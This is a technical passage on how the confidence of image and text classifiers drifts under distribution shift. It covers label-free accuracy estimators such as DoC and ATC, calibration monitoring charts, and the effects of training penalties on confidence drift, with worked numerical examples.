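|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.06 | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.89 | 0.29 |

Classifier A's average confidence falls by 0.15 in total and B's by 0.01. With 400 cases per stage and a standard deviation of 0.15, B's change is within the noise. Judging the two by drift alone would favor B, even though B ends with the larger gap between average confidence and accuracy (0.29 against A's 0.16). In the last stage, B is wrong on 40% of cases while its average confidence is close to 0.9, and by the bound above its ECE is at least 0.29.

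Classifier A is not well calibrated either, since its confidence falls only half as fast as its accuracy. The confidence of a perfectly calibrated classifier would have drifted the most, by 0.30.

The table doesn't show why accuracy fell. The later inputs may be harder for any classifier, or these two classifiers may be out of date. In *Tracking Adaptation Time*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) separate these causes by dividing a classifier's accuracy in a later period by the accuracy of a classifier trained on that period. If a new classifier trained on stage 5 reached an accuracy of only 0.62, the ratio would be 0.97. Retraining would then gain little, although recalibration could still help. If the new classifier reached 0.90, the ratio would be 0.67, and the old classifier would be out of date. In both cases, the old classifier's average confidence should fall to 0.60 to match its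 accuracy.

Iovine and colleagues use the ratio to define a *stability horizon*, the number of periods for which it stays above a chosen level. On satellite images, a continually fine-tuned network had an average horizon of 5.1 years, but the level was a lenient 0.6, which allows accuracy up to 40% below that of a newly trained network. The measure also requires labels from every later period, so it is mainly useful in retrospect.

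### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Since a calibrated classifier's average confidence equals its accuracy, average confidence can serve as an estimate of accuracy when there are no labels. For most networks under shift, that estimate is too high. In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) use the change in confidence instead, a method they call *difference of confidences* (DoC). In its plain form, the estimated accuracy in stage $t$ is

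$$\hat{a}_t = a_1 + (m_t - m_1).$$

This estimate is exact if and only if the signed gap is the same in both stages, so it corrects for a constant overstatement but not a growing one. For stage 5 of the example, it gives 0.75 for A and 0.89 for B, but the true accuracy is 0.60.

Guillory and colleagues' main version adds a regression. They measure DoC on labeled shifted datasets, fit a line relating it to the loss of accuracy, and apply that line to new shifts. This would work perfectly for A, whose accuracy always falls by exactly twice as much as its confidence. Neither this line nor any other formula based on average confidence can work for B, because B's average confidence stays at 0.89 in stages 3, 4 and 5 while its accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.72 to 0.60.

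A drift penalty, which adds to the training loss when average confidence differs between stages, can therefore remove a useful warning. If it holds confidence steady without making accuracy equally steady, it turns a classifier like A into one like B.

The researchers tested DoC with twelve types of network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They fitted the regressions on artificial corruptions and then estimated accuracy on six natural shifts, which included newly collected photographs, video frames, sketches and artistic renditions. The average error was 0.23 when they assumed that accuracy had not changed, 0.092 when they used average confidence as the estimate, 0.072 with plain DoC and 0.050 with DoC and the regression.

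They also tried several standard measures of the distance between two distributions, but none beat average confidence on natural shifts. On new artificial corruptions, one of them, the Fréchet distance, did as well as DoC, with an error of 0.039, so a study limited to corruptions would not have shown the difference between the two.

DoC did badly on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that its creators selected because a classifier got them wrong. DoC's average error there was 0.389, compared with 0.476 for average confidence. The regression also helped much less for networks trained with AugMix, the heavy alteration of training images described earlier, and for one it didn't help at all. Guillory and colleagues suggest that fitting the line on corruptions is misleading when training has already made the network resistant to them. Similarly, if any other change in training alters how confidence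 responds to shift, a line fitted for the old classifier may be wrong for the new one.

#### Counting cases below a threshold

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) replaces the average with a count. Its method, *average thresholded confidence* (ATC), uses labelled data from the original distribution to set a confidence threshold so that the share of cases below it equals the classifier's error rate. ATC then estimates the error rate on later cases as the share that fall below the same threshold. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 validation cases right and 100 cases have a confidence below 0.62. If 250 of the next 1,000 cases fall below 0.62, ATC estimates an accuracy of 0.75.

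ATC estimates the number of errors by counting the predictions below a confidence threshold. Some of these predictions may be correct, but on the original data the correct ones are as numerous as the errors above the threshold, so the total is right. The estimate stays accurate if the two numbers remain equal after the shift. ATC does not need calibrated confidence, since in a two-class problem temperature scaling moves the threshold and the confidences together and leaves the estimate unchanged.

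In the earlier example of two bell curves, ATC and DoC detect part of the accuracy drop in fog but miss the drop with the faulty camera. Accuracy on the original images was 0.84, so ATC sets its threshold at a confidence of about 0.66, which leaves 16% of those images below it. In fog, 23% of images fall below the threshold, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 0.77. DoC estimates 0.80, and the true accuracy is 0.69. With the faulty camera, the noise pushes images away from the boundary, and only 12% fall below the threshold. ATC and DoC both estimate 0.88, although accuracy has again fallen to 0.69.

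Garg and colleagues compared the methods on image and text datasets. The table shows each method's average error in estimating accuracy, in percentage points, for one network type, DenseNet-121, after temperature scaling on the original distribution. The DoC results are for the plain version of the method.

| Shift | Average confidence | DoC | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, artificial corruptions | 11.9 | 11.1 | 4.3 |
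| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Living17, subgroups seen in training | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.0 |
| Living17, new subgroups | 26.1 | 25.7 | 14.5 |

ATC was the most accurate on every line, but an error of 14.5 points on new subgroups is too large for most decisions. New subgroups are also common in deployment, for instance when a clinic starts treating a different group of patients. In a further test on Living17, Garg and colleagues fitted DoC's regression on the familiar subgroups and applied it to the new ones. The fitted relationship between confidence and accuracy did not carry over from one kind of shift to the other. It reduced the error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, which was still above ATC's 10.2.

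### What unlabelled data cannot settle

These estimators cannot be made reliable for every shift. Garg and colleagues consider the case where the full original distribution and the new distribution of inputs are known perfectly. They prove that, if the classifier can be any function of the input, its accuracy in a new stage is identifiable if and only if these distributions and any further assumptions determine the new $P(Y \mid X)$ uniquely.

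One direction is immediate, because a known $P(Y \mid X)$ determines the accuracy of any classifier. For the other direction, suppose two candidates for $P(Y \mid X)$ both fit the facts. Wherever they disagree, a classifier can pick a class that is less likely under the first than under the second. That classifier's accuracy is lower if the first candidate is true. The unlabelled data are identical under both candidates, so no calculation from them can show which accuracy is correct.

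In an invented example, half of a clinic's patients have a disease. A finding appears in 90% of the patients with the disease and 30% of those without it. The classifier predicts the disease when the finding appears and no disease otherwise. Its confidence is 0.75 with the finding and 0.875 without it, which matches its accuracy in each group. Average confidence and overall accuracy are both 0.80.

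Later, the share of patients with the finding falls from 60% to 42%, and average confidence rises to 0.82. Under covariate shift, accuracy also rises to 0.82, because each prediction is as reliable as before. Under label shift, the drop to 42% means the disease rate has fallen from 50% to 20%, and accuracy falls to 0.74. Because the inputs and confidences are the same in both cases, an estimator that relies only on them cannot be right about both.

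Garg and colleagues give a similar example with two bell curves and state that assuming label shift and assuming covariate shift lead to different errors for every classifier. That is slightly too strong, because in the earlier symmetrical bell-curve example, accuracy stays at 0.84 under both label shift and a covariate shift with the same inputs. Their main result does not depend on this claim.

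*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, a 2026 paper on monitoring risk decisions before outcomes are known, accepts confidence as a primary indicator of reliability only on the assumption that there is no concept shift. This is because concept shift can lower accuracy without changing any confidence scores.

### Later tests

In *Confidence and Dispersity Speak*, Deng, Suh and colleagues (2023) measured how closely each signal tracked accuracy across 95 corrupted versions of a test set. For six ImageNet networks, average confidence and DoC each explained about 91% of the variation in accuracy, and ATC about 92%. For one network that identifies bird species, the figures were only 30%, 31% and 35%. Average confidence and DoC performed similarly because, for a single classifier, plain DoC only adds a constant to average confidence. This can improve the estimated level of accuracy,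 but it doesn't change the ranking of the stages.

Deng and colleagues add a second signal, the spread of predictions over the classes. A network that fails on shifted images often assigns most of them to a few classes, and may do so with high confidence. Their measure, the nuclear norm of the matrix of class probabilities, is high when predictions are both confident and spread out. It explained 99% of the variation for the bird network. Label shift can also lower the measure, because even correct predictions concentrate in a few classes when those classes become more common. Deng and colleagues found that the measure held up under moderate imbalance but needed changes under severe imbalance.

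*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) also tests DoC and ATC on a heart-imaging task with artificial shifts and test sets that contain only the two rarest classes. The average error was 14.4 points for DoC and 3.2 for ATC. Applying the correction separately to each class reduced DoC's error to 5.1 points but hardly changed ATC's. This suggests that much of DoC's error came from applying one overall correction to classes with different gaps.

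Koebler, Decker and colleagues (2025) report the most relevant test for a sequence of stages in *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention*. They trained a small network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, then rotated the crescents by 2° at each of 100 steps. Average confidence, DoC and ATC all failed to track the gradual loss of accuracy. If the rotation is about the centre of the data, half a turn puts each class where the other began. The inputs then have the same distribution as at the start, so average confidence must return to its initial value even though nearly every prediction is wrong.

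Koebler and colleagues use the order of the stages to get around this. Their method links the points in each stage to nearby points in the previous one, back to the labelled first stage, and then carries the labels forward along these links. In the rotation test, this followed the decline better than any confidence-based estimate. The method assumes that nearby points in consecutive stages have similar labels, which may not hold after an abrupt change. The guaranteed limit on its error also grows with every stage, because each set of links can add new mistakes. The method therefore tracks its own uncertainty and, when this passes a threshold, selects the most uncertain cases for labelling.

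### Monitoring calibration with labels

Once labels arrive, the operator can test calibration directly. The simplest test compares each month's gap with its standard error and raises an alarm if the gap is too large. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, monthly testing has a 46% chance of producing at least one in a year, even if calibration is perfect throughout. Daily testing would produce about 18 false alarms a year.

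Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) adapt a standard tool of industrial quality control in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*. Their *CUSUM chart* accumulates evidence from one labelled case to the next. It covers two-class problems and needs only the predicted probabilities and the true outcomes. To set it up, the operator first recalibrates the classifier, then specifies the kind of miscalibration to look for with two parameters:

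$$\log\frac{g}{1-g} = \log\delta + \gamma \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Here $p$ is the stated probability of an event and $g$ is its probability if calibration has failed in the specified way. A $\delta$ other than 1 makes all events more or less likely than stated. A $\gamma$ below 1 means the stated probabilities are too extreme, and it has the same effect as a temperature of $1/\gamma$.

For each labelled case, the chart compares how likely the outcome was under $g$ and under $p$. With $n_t$ cases at time $t$, it adds up the logarithms of these ratios to get $W_t$ and updates the running total:

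$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + W_t).$$

Suppose the operator looks for overconfidence with $\gamma = 1/2$, and the classifier gives a probability of 0.9 that an image shows a vehicle. The odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, so $g = 0.75$. If the image shows a vehicle, the total changes by $\log(0.75/0.9) = -0.18$. If it doesn't, the total rises by $\log(0.25/0.1) = 0.92$. When 90% of such images show vehicles, the average change is −0.07 and the total keeps returning to zero. When only 75% do, the average change is +0.09 and the total climbs.

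The alarm limit comes from simulation. At each step, a program draws thousands of sets of artificial outcomes from the stated probabilities, so the probabilities are calibrated for these outcomes. It then updates the total for each set. The limit is the value that only a small, chosen share of these totals exceed. The limit adjusts when the mix of predictions changes.

In simulations with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 200 per time point, the chart raised an alarm after an average of 205 to 234 time points when the predictions were calibrated and 14 to 43 when they were not. These conditions were favourable, because Franck and colleagues set each chart to detect exactly the miscalibration they had introduced.

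In their image experiment, a network classifies each CIFAR-10 picture as a vehicle or an animal. A network trained on all the classes was so overconfident before recalibration that the fitted correction had $\delta = 0.89$ and $\gamma = 0.17$, which turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.66. To create a shift, the researchers trained and recalibrated a second network without any birds or aeroplanes. They then monitored it on 3,500 images from the remaining classes, and the chart raised no alarm. From image 3,501 on, half of the images showed birds or aeroplanes, and the chart raised an alarm at image 3,533. Its limit was strict enough that a calibrated classifier would cause a false alarm about once in 100,000 images.

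Detection within 33 images is fast, but the change was abrupt and every label was available immediately. Franck and colleagues expect slower detection if new kinds of object appear only occasionally. Charts set to detect probabilities that were too extreme, or events that were more common than predicted, caught the change, while charts set for the opposite errors missed it. An operator who doesn't know which error to expect therefore needs several charts, and each one adds false alarms. Franck and colleagues also advise against simply recalibrating after an alarm, since the cause may be a new kind of input that the classifier was never trained to recognize.

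A CUSUM chart that runs for long enough will raise a false alarm. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) describes a monitor that limits the chance of *ever* raising one, for example to 5%. It works like a series of fair bets. For each new outcome, the monitor calculates where it falls within the predicted distribution and ranks that value among all earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The monitor bets on the ranks that have come up most often, and its stake grows only if the pattern continues. It raises an alarm once the stake has grown 20-fold, because the chance of that ever happening in a fair game is at most 5%. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) recommends such bets, called *e-values*, for continuous monitoring because they stay valid however often someone checks the result.

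Farran's monitor tests for calibration stability, while the CUSUM chart tests for calibration. A classifier with a constant gap of +0.15 would set off a suitable CUSUM chart but not Farran's monitor, which responds only to changes. The monitor can detect a change only for a limited time, because the new values gradually become part of the history it uses for comparison. Farran tested it on artificial regression data, where its detection rates were competitive with those of the best existing detectors, but its alarms came much later when the change affected only some of the inputs. Its performance on classifiers is still unknown.

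Some monitors are designed to ignore part of the calibration error. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) tracks only the calibration slope of credit models, and takes the monthly number of defaults as given so that a change in the overall level of risk cannot cause an alarm. This distinguishes new errors in which borrowers the model rates as risky from a general rise in defaults. A lender that sets aside money according to the predicted number of defaults would need a second monitor for the overall level of risk.

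These monitors all need outcomes to detect a change. If it takes a year to learn whether a borrower will repay a loan, even an alarm raised after 33 labelled cases comes at least a year after the change.

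## Training with a penalty on drift in average confidence

A drift penalty increases the training loss whenever average confidence differs between stages. It is meant to prevent drift, which monitoring can only detect after it has happened. The penalty requires no labels, but it penalizes every change in average confidence, even one that correctly follows a change in accuracy. A network can also reduce the penalty without becoming more reliable.

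### The objective and its gradient

Let $L_{\text{class}}$ be the ordinary classification loss, such as cross-entropy on labelled examples, and let $m_t$ be the average confidence in stage $t$ under the current parameters $\theta$. The most direct way to write the idea is

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{class}}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_{t=2}^{T} (m_t - m_{t-1})^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. This *successive* penalty compares each stage with the one before it. An *anchored* penalty compares every stage with a fixed reference value $m_0$, normally the average confidence in the first stage:

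$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{class}}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_{t=2}^{T} (m_t - m_0)^2.$$

Neither formula seems to have been published as a method, although several published methods penalize related quantities. There are therefore no benchmark results for either formula, and their behaviour has to be worked out from the formulas themselves and from invented examples.

Both versions of the penalty need inputs from several stages during training. Data from after release isn't available yet, so the developer has to use past stages, such as the last twelve months of X-rays, or simulate shifts, for example by darkening or blurring images. The anchored penalty suits simulated shifts that have no natural order, because it needs only a reference, whereas the successive penalty needs the stages in order.

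Write $R$ for the sum in the successive penalty. For a stage with a neighbour on each side,

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial m_t} = 2\,(2m_t - m_{t-1} - m_{t+1}),$$

so training moves each average towards the midpoint of its two neighbours. If confidence falls in equal steps, every middle stage is already at that midpoint, and the penalty at first acts only on the first and last stages. The corresponding derivative for the anchored penalty is $2(m_t - m_0)$, which pulls every stage towards the reference in proportion to its distance.

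To reach the parameters, the gradient passes through the confidence of each input, since $\partial m_t / \partial \theta$ is the mean of $\partial c(x) / \partial \theta$ over the stage. The derivatives of softmax, which *Maximum Entropy Regularization and Chinese Text Recognition* (2020) sets out, show how strongly each input contributes. If the network predicts class $j$ with probability $p_j$, then

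$$\frac{\partial p_j}{\partial z_j} = p_j(1 - p_j), \qquad \frac{\partial p_j}{\partial z_k} = -p_j\,p_k \quad \text{for } k \neq j.$$

The factor p(1 − p), where p is the confidence, is 0.16 at p = 0.80 but only 0.001 at p = 0.999. The penalty therefore mostly changes predictions of moderate confidence and has little effect on extreme ones.

Small training batches cause a further problem. If a batch contains $n$ inputs from each of two stages, and confidence has standard deviation $s$ in both, the expected squared difference between the batch averages is

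$$(m_t - m_{t-1})^2 + \frac{2s^2}{n}.$$

With a standard deviation of 0.15 and 64 inputs per stage, the second term is 0.0007, which is more than the 0.0004 that a real step of 0.02 adds. Training can shrink this term only by making the confidences within a stage more alike, which removes the distinction between easy and doubtful cases. Larger batches reduce the problem. The developer can also draw two independent pairs of batches and multiply the difference in average confidence from one pair by that from the other. The expected product is exactly the squared drift.

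### Slow drift under the two variants

If average confidence falls by 0.02 in each of ten steps, the successive penalty is

$$10 \times 0.02^2 = 0.004,$$

while the anchored penalty is

$$0.02^2 + 0.04^2 + \dots + 0.20^2 = 0.154.$$

If confidence fell by the same total of 0.20 in a single step, this would add 0.04 to the successive penalty, ten times as much as the slow fall. The successive penalty therefore penalizes slow drift much less than sudden jumps, even if confidence ends up far from where it started.

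The penalties also depend on the length of the stages. If the developer halves each stage, so that the same fall takes twenty steps of 0.01, the successive penalty drops to 0.002 and the anchored penalty rises to 0.287. A value of $\lambda$ that suits monthly stages will therefore not suit fortnightly ones. Dividing the anchored sum by the number of stages would mostly correct this, but dividing the successive sum would make it depend even more on stage length.

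When shifts recur, the anchored penalty can be smaller than the successive one. In the earlier example of weekdays and weekends, where average confidence alternates between 0.90 and 0.80, the successive penalty totals 0.04 over the five stages and the anchored penalty totals 0.02, because a return to 0.90 adds nothing to the anchored penalty.

Anchoring can also hinder a classifier that needs to learn from later stages. Some evidence for this comes from *continual learning*, in which a network learns a series of tasks one after another. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) examines how a network's internal representation of its first task changes as it learns more image-classification tasks. When training included stored examples from earlier tasks, the network still performed those tasks well even though the representation kept drifting. Anchoring the representation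 suppressed the drift but made new tasks harder to learn. The experiment concerned internal representations, not confidence, so it supports only the general point that drift may be a harmless by-product of useful learning.

### Choosing the weight

The effect of $\lambda$ depends on whether accuracy changes and on which stages have labels. Suppose a two-class network trains on two stages of equal size. It is right 90% of the time in the first stage and 70% in the second, and it gives every input within a stage the same confidence. The table shows the confidences that minimize the total loss, with cross-entropy averaged over both stages.

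| $\lambda$ | Confidence, stage 1 | Confidence, stage 2 | Gap, stage 1 | Gap, stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.700 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.855 | 0.765 | −0.045 | +0.065 |
| 10 | 0.810 | 0.795 | −0.090 | +0.095 |
| Very large | 0.800 | 0.800 | −0.100 | +0.100 |

Without the penalty, confidence matches accuracy in both stages. As $\lambda$ grows, the network becomes underconfident in the first stage and overconfident in the second. With a very large $\lambda$, average confidence is flat and the two calibration errors add up to 0.20, the full drop in accuracy, as the earlier bound on ECE requires.

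These results assume that both stages have labels. If only the first does, cross-entropy holds first-stage confidence at 0.90 but has no influence on the second stage. For any $\lambda$ above zero, the total loss is then lowest when second-stage confidence is also 0.90, which is overconfident by 0.20. A smaller $\lambda$ weakens the pull towards this minimum but does not move it. In a real network the two stages share parameters, so the result would probably be less extreme. Still, a developer is most likely to want a label-free penalty when later labels are missing, which is also when no term in the loss counteracts the overconfidence the penalty can cause.

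There is no standard value of $\lambda$. The penalty is usually small next to a cross-entropy of a few tenths, so a weight of 1 may have little effect on slow drift. A reasonable procedure is to train with several values, including zero, and compare the signed gap, Brier score and accuracy on each of several labelled stages held out from training. The size of the penalty does not show which $\lambda$ is best, because it tends to fall as $\lambda$ rises whether or not calibration improves.

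*InTAct* (2025), a continual learning method, has a comparable weight on a term that limits changes in a network's internal activations. On ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions of familiar objects, larger weights lowered accuracy because they limited how much the network could adapt to new kinds of image. A drift penalty on confidence might behave differently, but the result is a reason to start with small weights and to check accuracy along with calibration.

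The developer also has to choose which inputs to compute the penalty on. A network that has fitted its training examples gives nearly all of them a confidence close to 1, so drift measured on them will look smaller than it is. *Calibrating Bayesian Learning via Regularization, Confidence Minimization, and Selective Inference* (Huang, Park and Simeone, 2024) describes a remedy from work on calibration penalties, which is to split the training data and use one part for the classification loss and the other for the penalty.

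### Steady confidence without better predictions

A network can reduce a drift penalty just by rescaling its logits. Suppose there are three classes and two stages, and every input has logits (4, 1, 0) in the first stage and (2, 1, 0) in the second. The table shows what happens at three temperatures.

| Temperature | Confidence, stage 1 | Confidence, stage 2 | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
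| 1 | 0.936 | 0.665 | 0.0734 |
| 10 | 0.415 | 0.367 | 0.0023 |
| 0.25 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.0003 |

At a temperature of 10, the squared difference falls by about 97%, but the classifier still predicts the first class for every input. If the original confidences were correct, the classifier is underconfident by 0.52 in the first stage and 0.30 in the second. At a temperature of 0.25, the squared difference falls by more than 99%, and the classifier is overconfident in both stages.

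On training examples that the network already classifies correctly, only one of these solutions increases the classification loss. A temperature of 10 raises the average cross-entropy from 0.24 to 0.94, so $\lambda$ would have to be about 10 for the smaller penalty to offset the increase. A temperature of 0.25 lowers the cross-entropy to 0.01, so a network that has fitted its training set can reduce both terms at once by becoming more overconfident. Labelled examples outside the training set would reveal this overconfidence, because cross-entropy rises sharply when a confident prediction is wrong.

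Changes in confidence within a stage can also cancel. Suppose half of a stage's inputs become harder and the classifier's confidence on them correctly falls from 0.90 to 0.80. If its confidence on the other half rises from 0.90 to 1.00, the average stays at 0.90 and the penalty stays at zero, although confidence on the second half is now too high.

In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) show experimentally that a badly miscalibrated classifier can pass a test of steadiness. They studied a *consistency score*, which measures how little a classifier's output changes when its input changes slightly. They altered each image in six mild ways, including a 2° rotation, a slight blur and JPEG compression. The score averages two numbers: the share of alterations that leave the predicted class unchanged, and 1 minus the mean absolute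 change in confidence.

In one test, Kalita and Singh kept the features of a CIFAR-10 network fixed and trained only its final layer, or *head*. A fully trained head had an accuracy of 0.921 and a mean confidence of 0.963. Another head, trained for just 50 steps, had an accuracy of 0.793 but a mean confidence of 0.255, not far above the 0.10 of a uniform guess among ten classes. Its consistency score was between 0.937 and 0.945, depending on how they measured the change in confidence, compared with 0.942 to 0.955 for the fully trained head. They had predicted that at least one of the measures would expose such a head, but none did, and the problem showed up only when they subtracted accuracy from mean confidence, which gave −0.538.

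This experiment compared versions of the same image rather than successive stages with new inputs and possibly new class proportions. But as in the temperature example, confidence can't change much when the logits are close together.

Kalita and Singh also found classifiers whose predictions were stable but often wrong. On a set of retinal scans, one classifier had a consistency score of 0.930 but an accuracy of 0.629. It recognized only 12% of the scans that showed drusen, a type of deposit under the retina, and its wrong predictions for those scans were as stable as its other predictions.

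### Published penalties on related quantities

Dong and colleagues come closest to a drift penalty with their *expectation consistency loss*, which builds on their theorem about covariate shift. It uses a labelled dataset from one distribution, the source, and an unlabelled dataset from another, the target. An extra output layer, trained on the source labels, estimates the true class probabilities of each input. The method then groups inputs by the classifier's confidence and compares the average estimates in each group:

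$$L_{\text{ECL}} = \sum_{b} w_b\,\bigl\lVert q_b^{\text{source}} - q_b^{\text{target}} \bigr\rVert,$$

where $q_b$ is the average list of estimated class probabilities in group $b$ and $w_b$ is the share of target inputs in that group. Training adds this loss, with a weight, to cross-entropy. Dong and colleagues also give a version that runs on small batches. It keeps a trainable estimate of each group's average, and they prove that the resulting gradients are correct on average.

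This loss does not penalize a change in average confidence by itself. If the target data contain more inputs whose class is uncertain, average confidence falls, but the loss stays at zero as long as a given confidence still corresponds to the same class probabilities. A drift penalty would be positive in that case, even though calibration has not changed.

However, the method depends on the extra layer's estimates, which come from source labels. In the earlier example, where fog changes the class probability for a given value of $x$, an extra layer that also takes $x$ as input would give the same estimate in clear weather and in fog. The loss would be zero even though the classifier had become overconfident.

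Other methods penalize changes between stages in quantities other than confidence. *Regularizing modality contribution drift in multimodal continual learning* (2026) uses the successive form to penalize stage-to-stage changes in how much each type of input, such as image or sound, contributes to a prediction. *SegReg* (2026), a method for outlining structures in medical images, is closer to the anchored form because it pulls a network's internal features towards a fixed bell-curve distribution at every training stage. *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift* (Landers, 2026) smooths a classifier's response in the directions in which its inputs drift.

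Similar terms can also refer to different problems. In *Perception and Semantic Aware Regularization for Sequential Confidence Calibration* (2023), the sequence is a string of text in a photograph, not a series of deployment stages, although the experiments include blurred and noisy versions of the test images. The "classifier shift" in *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking* (Ni, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is not a change in the data.

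### Entropy penalties and label smoothing

Entropy penalties and label smoothing are much more common than any penalty on drift. They lower the level of confidence on every training example and take no account of stages. *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (2017) introduces an entropy penalty of the form

$$L = L_{\text{class}} - \beta H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k.$$

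The entropy $H(p)$ is highest when all classes have equal probability. Its derivative with respect to a logit is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k} = p_k\bigl(-\log p_k - H(p)\bigr).$$

$H(p)$ is the probability-weighted average of $-\log p_k$ over the classes, so $-\log p_k$ for the most likely class is never more than $H(p)$. The penalty therefore pushes the top logit down unless all the classes are already equally likely. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network trained with dropout alone gave probabilities near 0 or 1, while the entropy penalty and label smoothing each produced a smoother distribution.

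Label smoothing has a similar effect. Han, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Learning*, split its loss into two parts:

$$L_{\text{smooth}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,L_{\text{CE}}(p, y) + \varepsilon\,L_{\text{CE}}(p, u),$$

where $y$ is the true label and $u$ gives every class the same probability. The second part pulls every prediction towards equal probabilities. Han and colleagues object that both methods treat easy and hard examples alike. Strong regularization can make a network underconfident on cases it should recognize easily, while weak regularization can leave it overconfident on hard ones. Their own method regularizes mainly the examples that appear to be beyond the network's ability.

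The example with accuracies of 0.90 and 0.70 makes the difference from a drift penalty concrete:

| Training term | Confidence, stage 1 | Confidence, stage 2 | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 0.700 | −0.200 |
| Label smoothing, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ | 0.880 | 0.690 | −0.190 |
| Entropy penalty, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.879 | 0.683 | −0.196 |
| Drift penalty, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.855 | 0.765 | −0.090 |

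Label smoothing and the entropy penalty lower both confidences slightly and leave most of the difference between them, so confidence still follows accuracy. The drift penalty removes more than half of the difference.

A drift penalty also has different minima from an entropy penalty or label smoothing. *An Exploration into why Output Regularization Mitigates Label Noise* (2021) notes that the latter two are lowest when all the logits are equal, which happens only when every class has the same predicted probability. A drift penalty is zero for any constant average confidence from $1/K$ to 1, where $K$ is the number of classes, so it leaves the level of confidence entirely to the classification loss. A developer might add label smoothing to a drift penalty to discourage overconfidence, but the two together still contain no information about accuracy in an unlabelled stage.

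The level of confidence can matter more than its drift if a network is overconfident everywhere. This may be why combining entropy regularization with label smoothing did well under shift in the comparison by Roschewitz and colleagues, even though neither term involves a shift.

### Penalizing changes in the confidence gap

If confidence should follow accuracy, the natural quantity to hold steady is the confidence gap. *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios* (2020) takes this as its aim for inputs that gradually move away from the training distribution, and seeks confidence that matches accuracy at every stage. With $g_t = m_t - a_t$, the corresponding successive penalty is

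$$\lambda \sum_{t=2}^{T} (g_t - g_{t-1})^2.$$

It ranks classifiers very differently than a drift penalty does. The table shows the penalties, with $\lambda = 1$, for the earlier five-stage deployment in which accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.60. The table also adds a third classifier, whose average confidence equals its accuracy in every stage.

| Classifier | Gap in stage 5 | Successive drift penalty | Anchored drift penalty | Penalty on gap changes |
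|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.29 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.0249 |
| A | 0.16 | 0.0065 | 0.0335 | 0.0065 |
| Confidence equals accuracy | 0 | 0.0260 | 0.1340 | 0 |

Both drift penalties are lowest for B and highest for the classifier whose confidence is right on average. The penalty on changes in the gap reverses this order.

This penalty needs labels from every stage, which limits its use. Accuracy is based on a count of correct predictions, so a tiny change in the parameters usually doesn't alter it, and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. In practice, training would treat $a_t$ as a constant at each step and adjust only the confidence. The estimates are also noisier. With 400 labelled cases per stage, an accuracy near 0.8 and no real change in the gap, noise alone adds about 0.0007 to the penalty for each pair of stages.

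The penalty is also zero for a classifier that is overconfident by 0.15 in every stage. Penalizing the sum of $g_t^2$ instead would favour small, steady gaps, but overconfidence at one confidence level could still cancel underconfidence at another.

Existing calibration penalties address that cancellation. The *maximum mean calibration error* (MMCE), which Huang and colleagues use as their main example, is

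$$\text{MMCE} = \left(\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e_i\,e_j\,\kappa(c_i, c_j)\right)^{1/2},$$

where $c_i$ is the confidence of prediction $i$, and $e_i$ is 1 minus that confidence if the prediction is correct and minus the confidence if it is wrong. The kernel $\kappa$ is typically largest when two confidences are close. Pairs at similar confidence therefore count most, and an error at 0.9 does little to offset one at 0.6. A developer with labels from several stages could compute MMCE separately in each and add the results.

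Reducing this penalty to zero doesn't guarantee a useful classifier. Huang and colleagues point out that if all classes are equally common, a model that ignores its input and gives each class the same probability is perfectly calibrated. The classification loss has to keep the predictions informative.

*A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2022) reports results for another penalty that uses labels, the *multi-class difference in confidence and accuracy* (MDCA), which covers all the classes instead of only the predicted one. On CIFAR-100, it reduced ECE to 0.72%, compared with 1.90% for the best earlier method. Under domain shift on PACS, whose images range from photographs to sketches, a ResNet-18 trained with MDCA had an average ECE of 19.7%, compared with 24.2% for the best earlier method. The penalty helped in both cases, but an error of nearly 20% is too large for most decisions. MDCA uses labels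 from the training distribution, which can't correct a gap that appears only after a shift.

### When steady confidence is the right target

A drift penalty makes most sense when a shift changes how the inputs look but not how often the classifier is right. Suppose a hospital replaces its scanner, and the new images have higher contrast. The patients are similar, the predicted classes stay the same and accuracy remains at 0.80, but the difference between the two logits doubles. A confidence of 0.80 then becomes 0.94. The penalty would pull the average back towards 0.80 and correct the error without labels from the new scanner.

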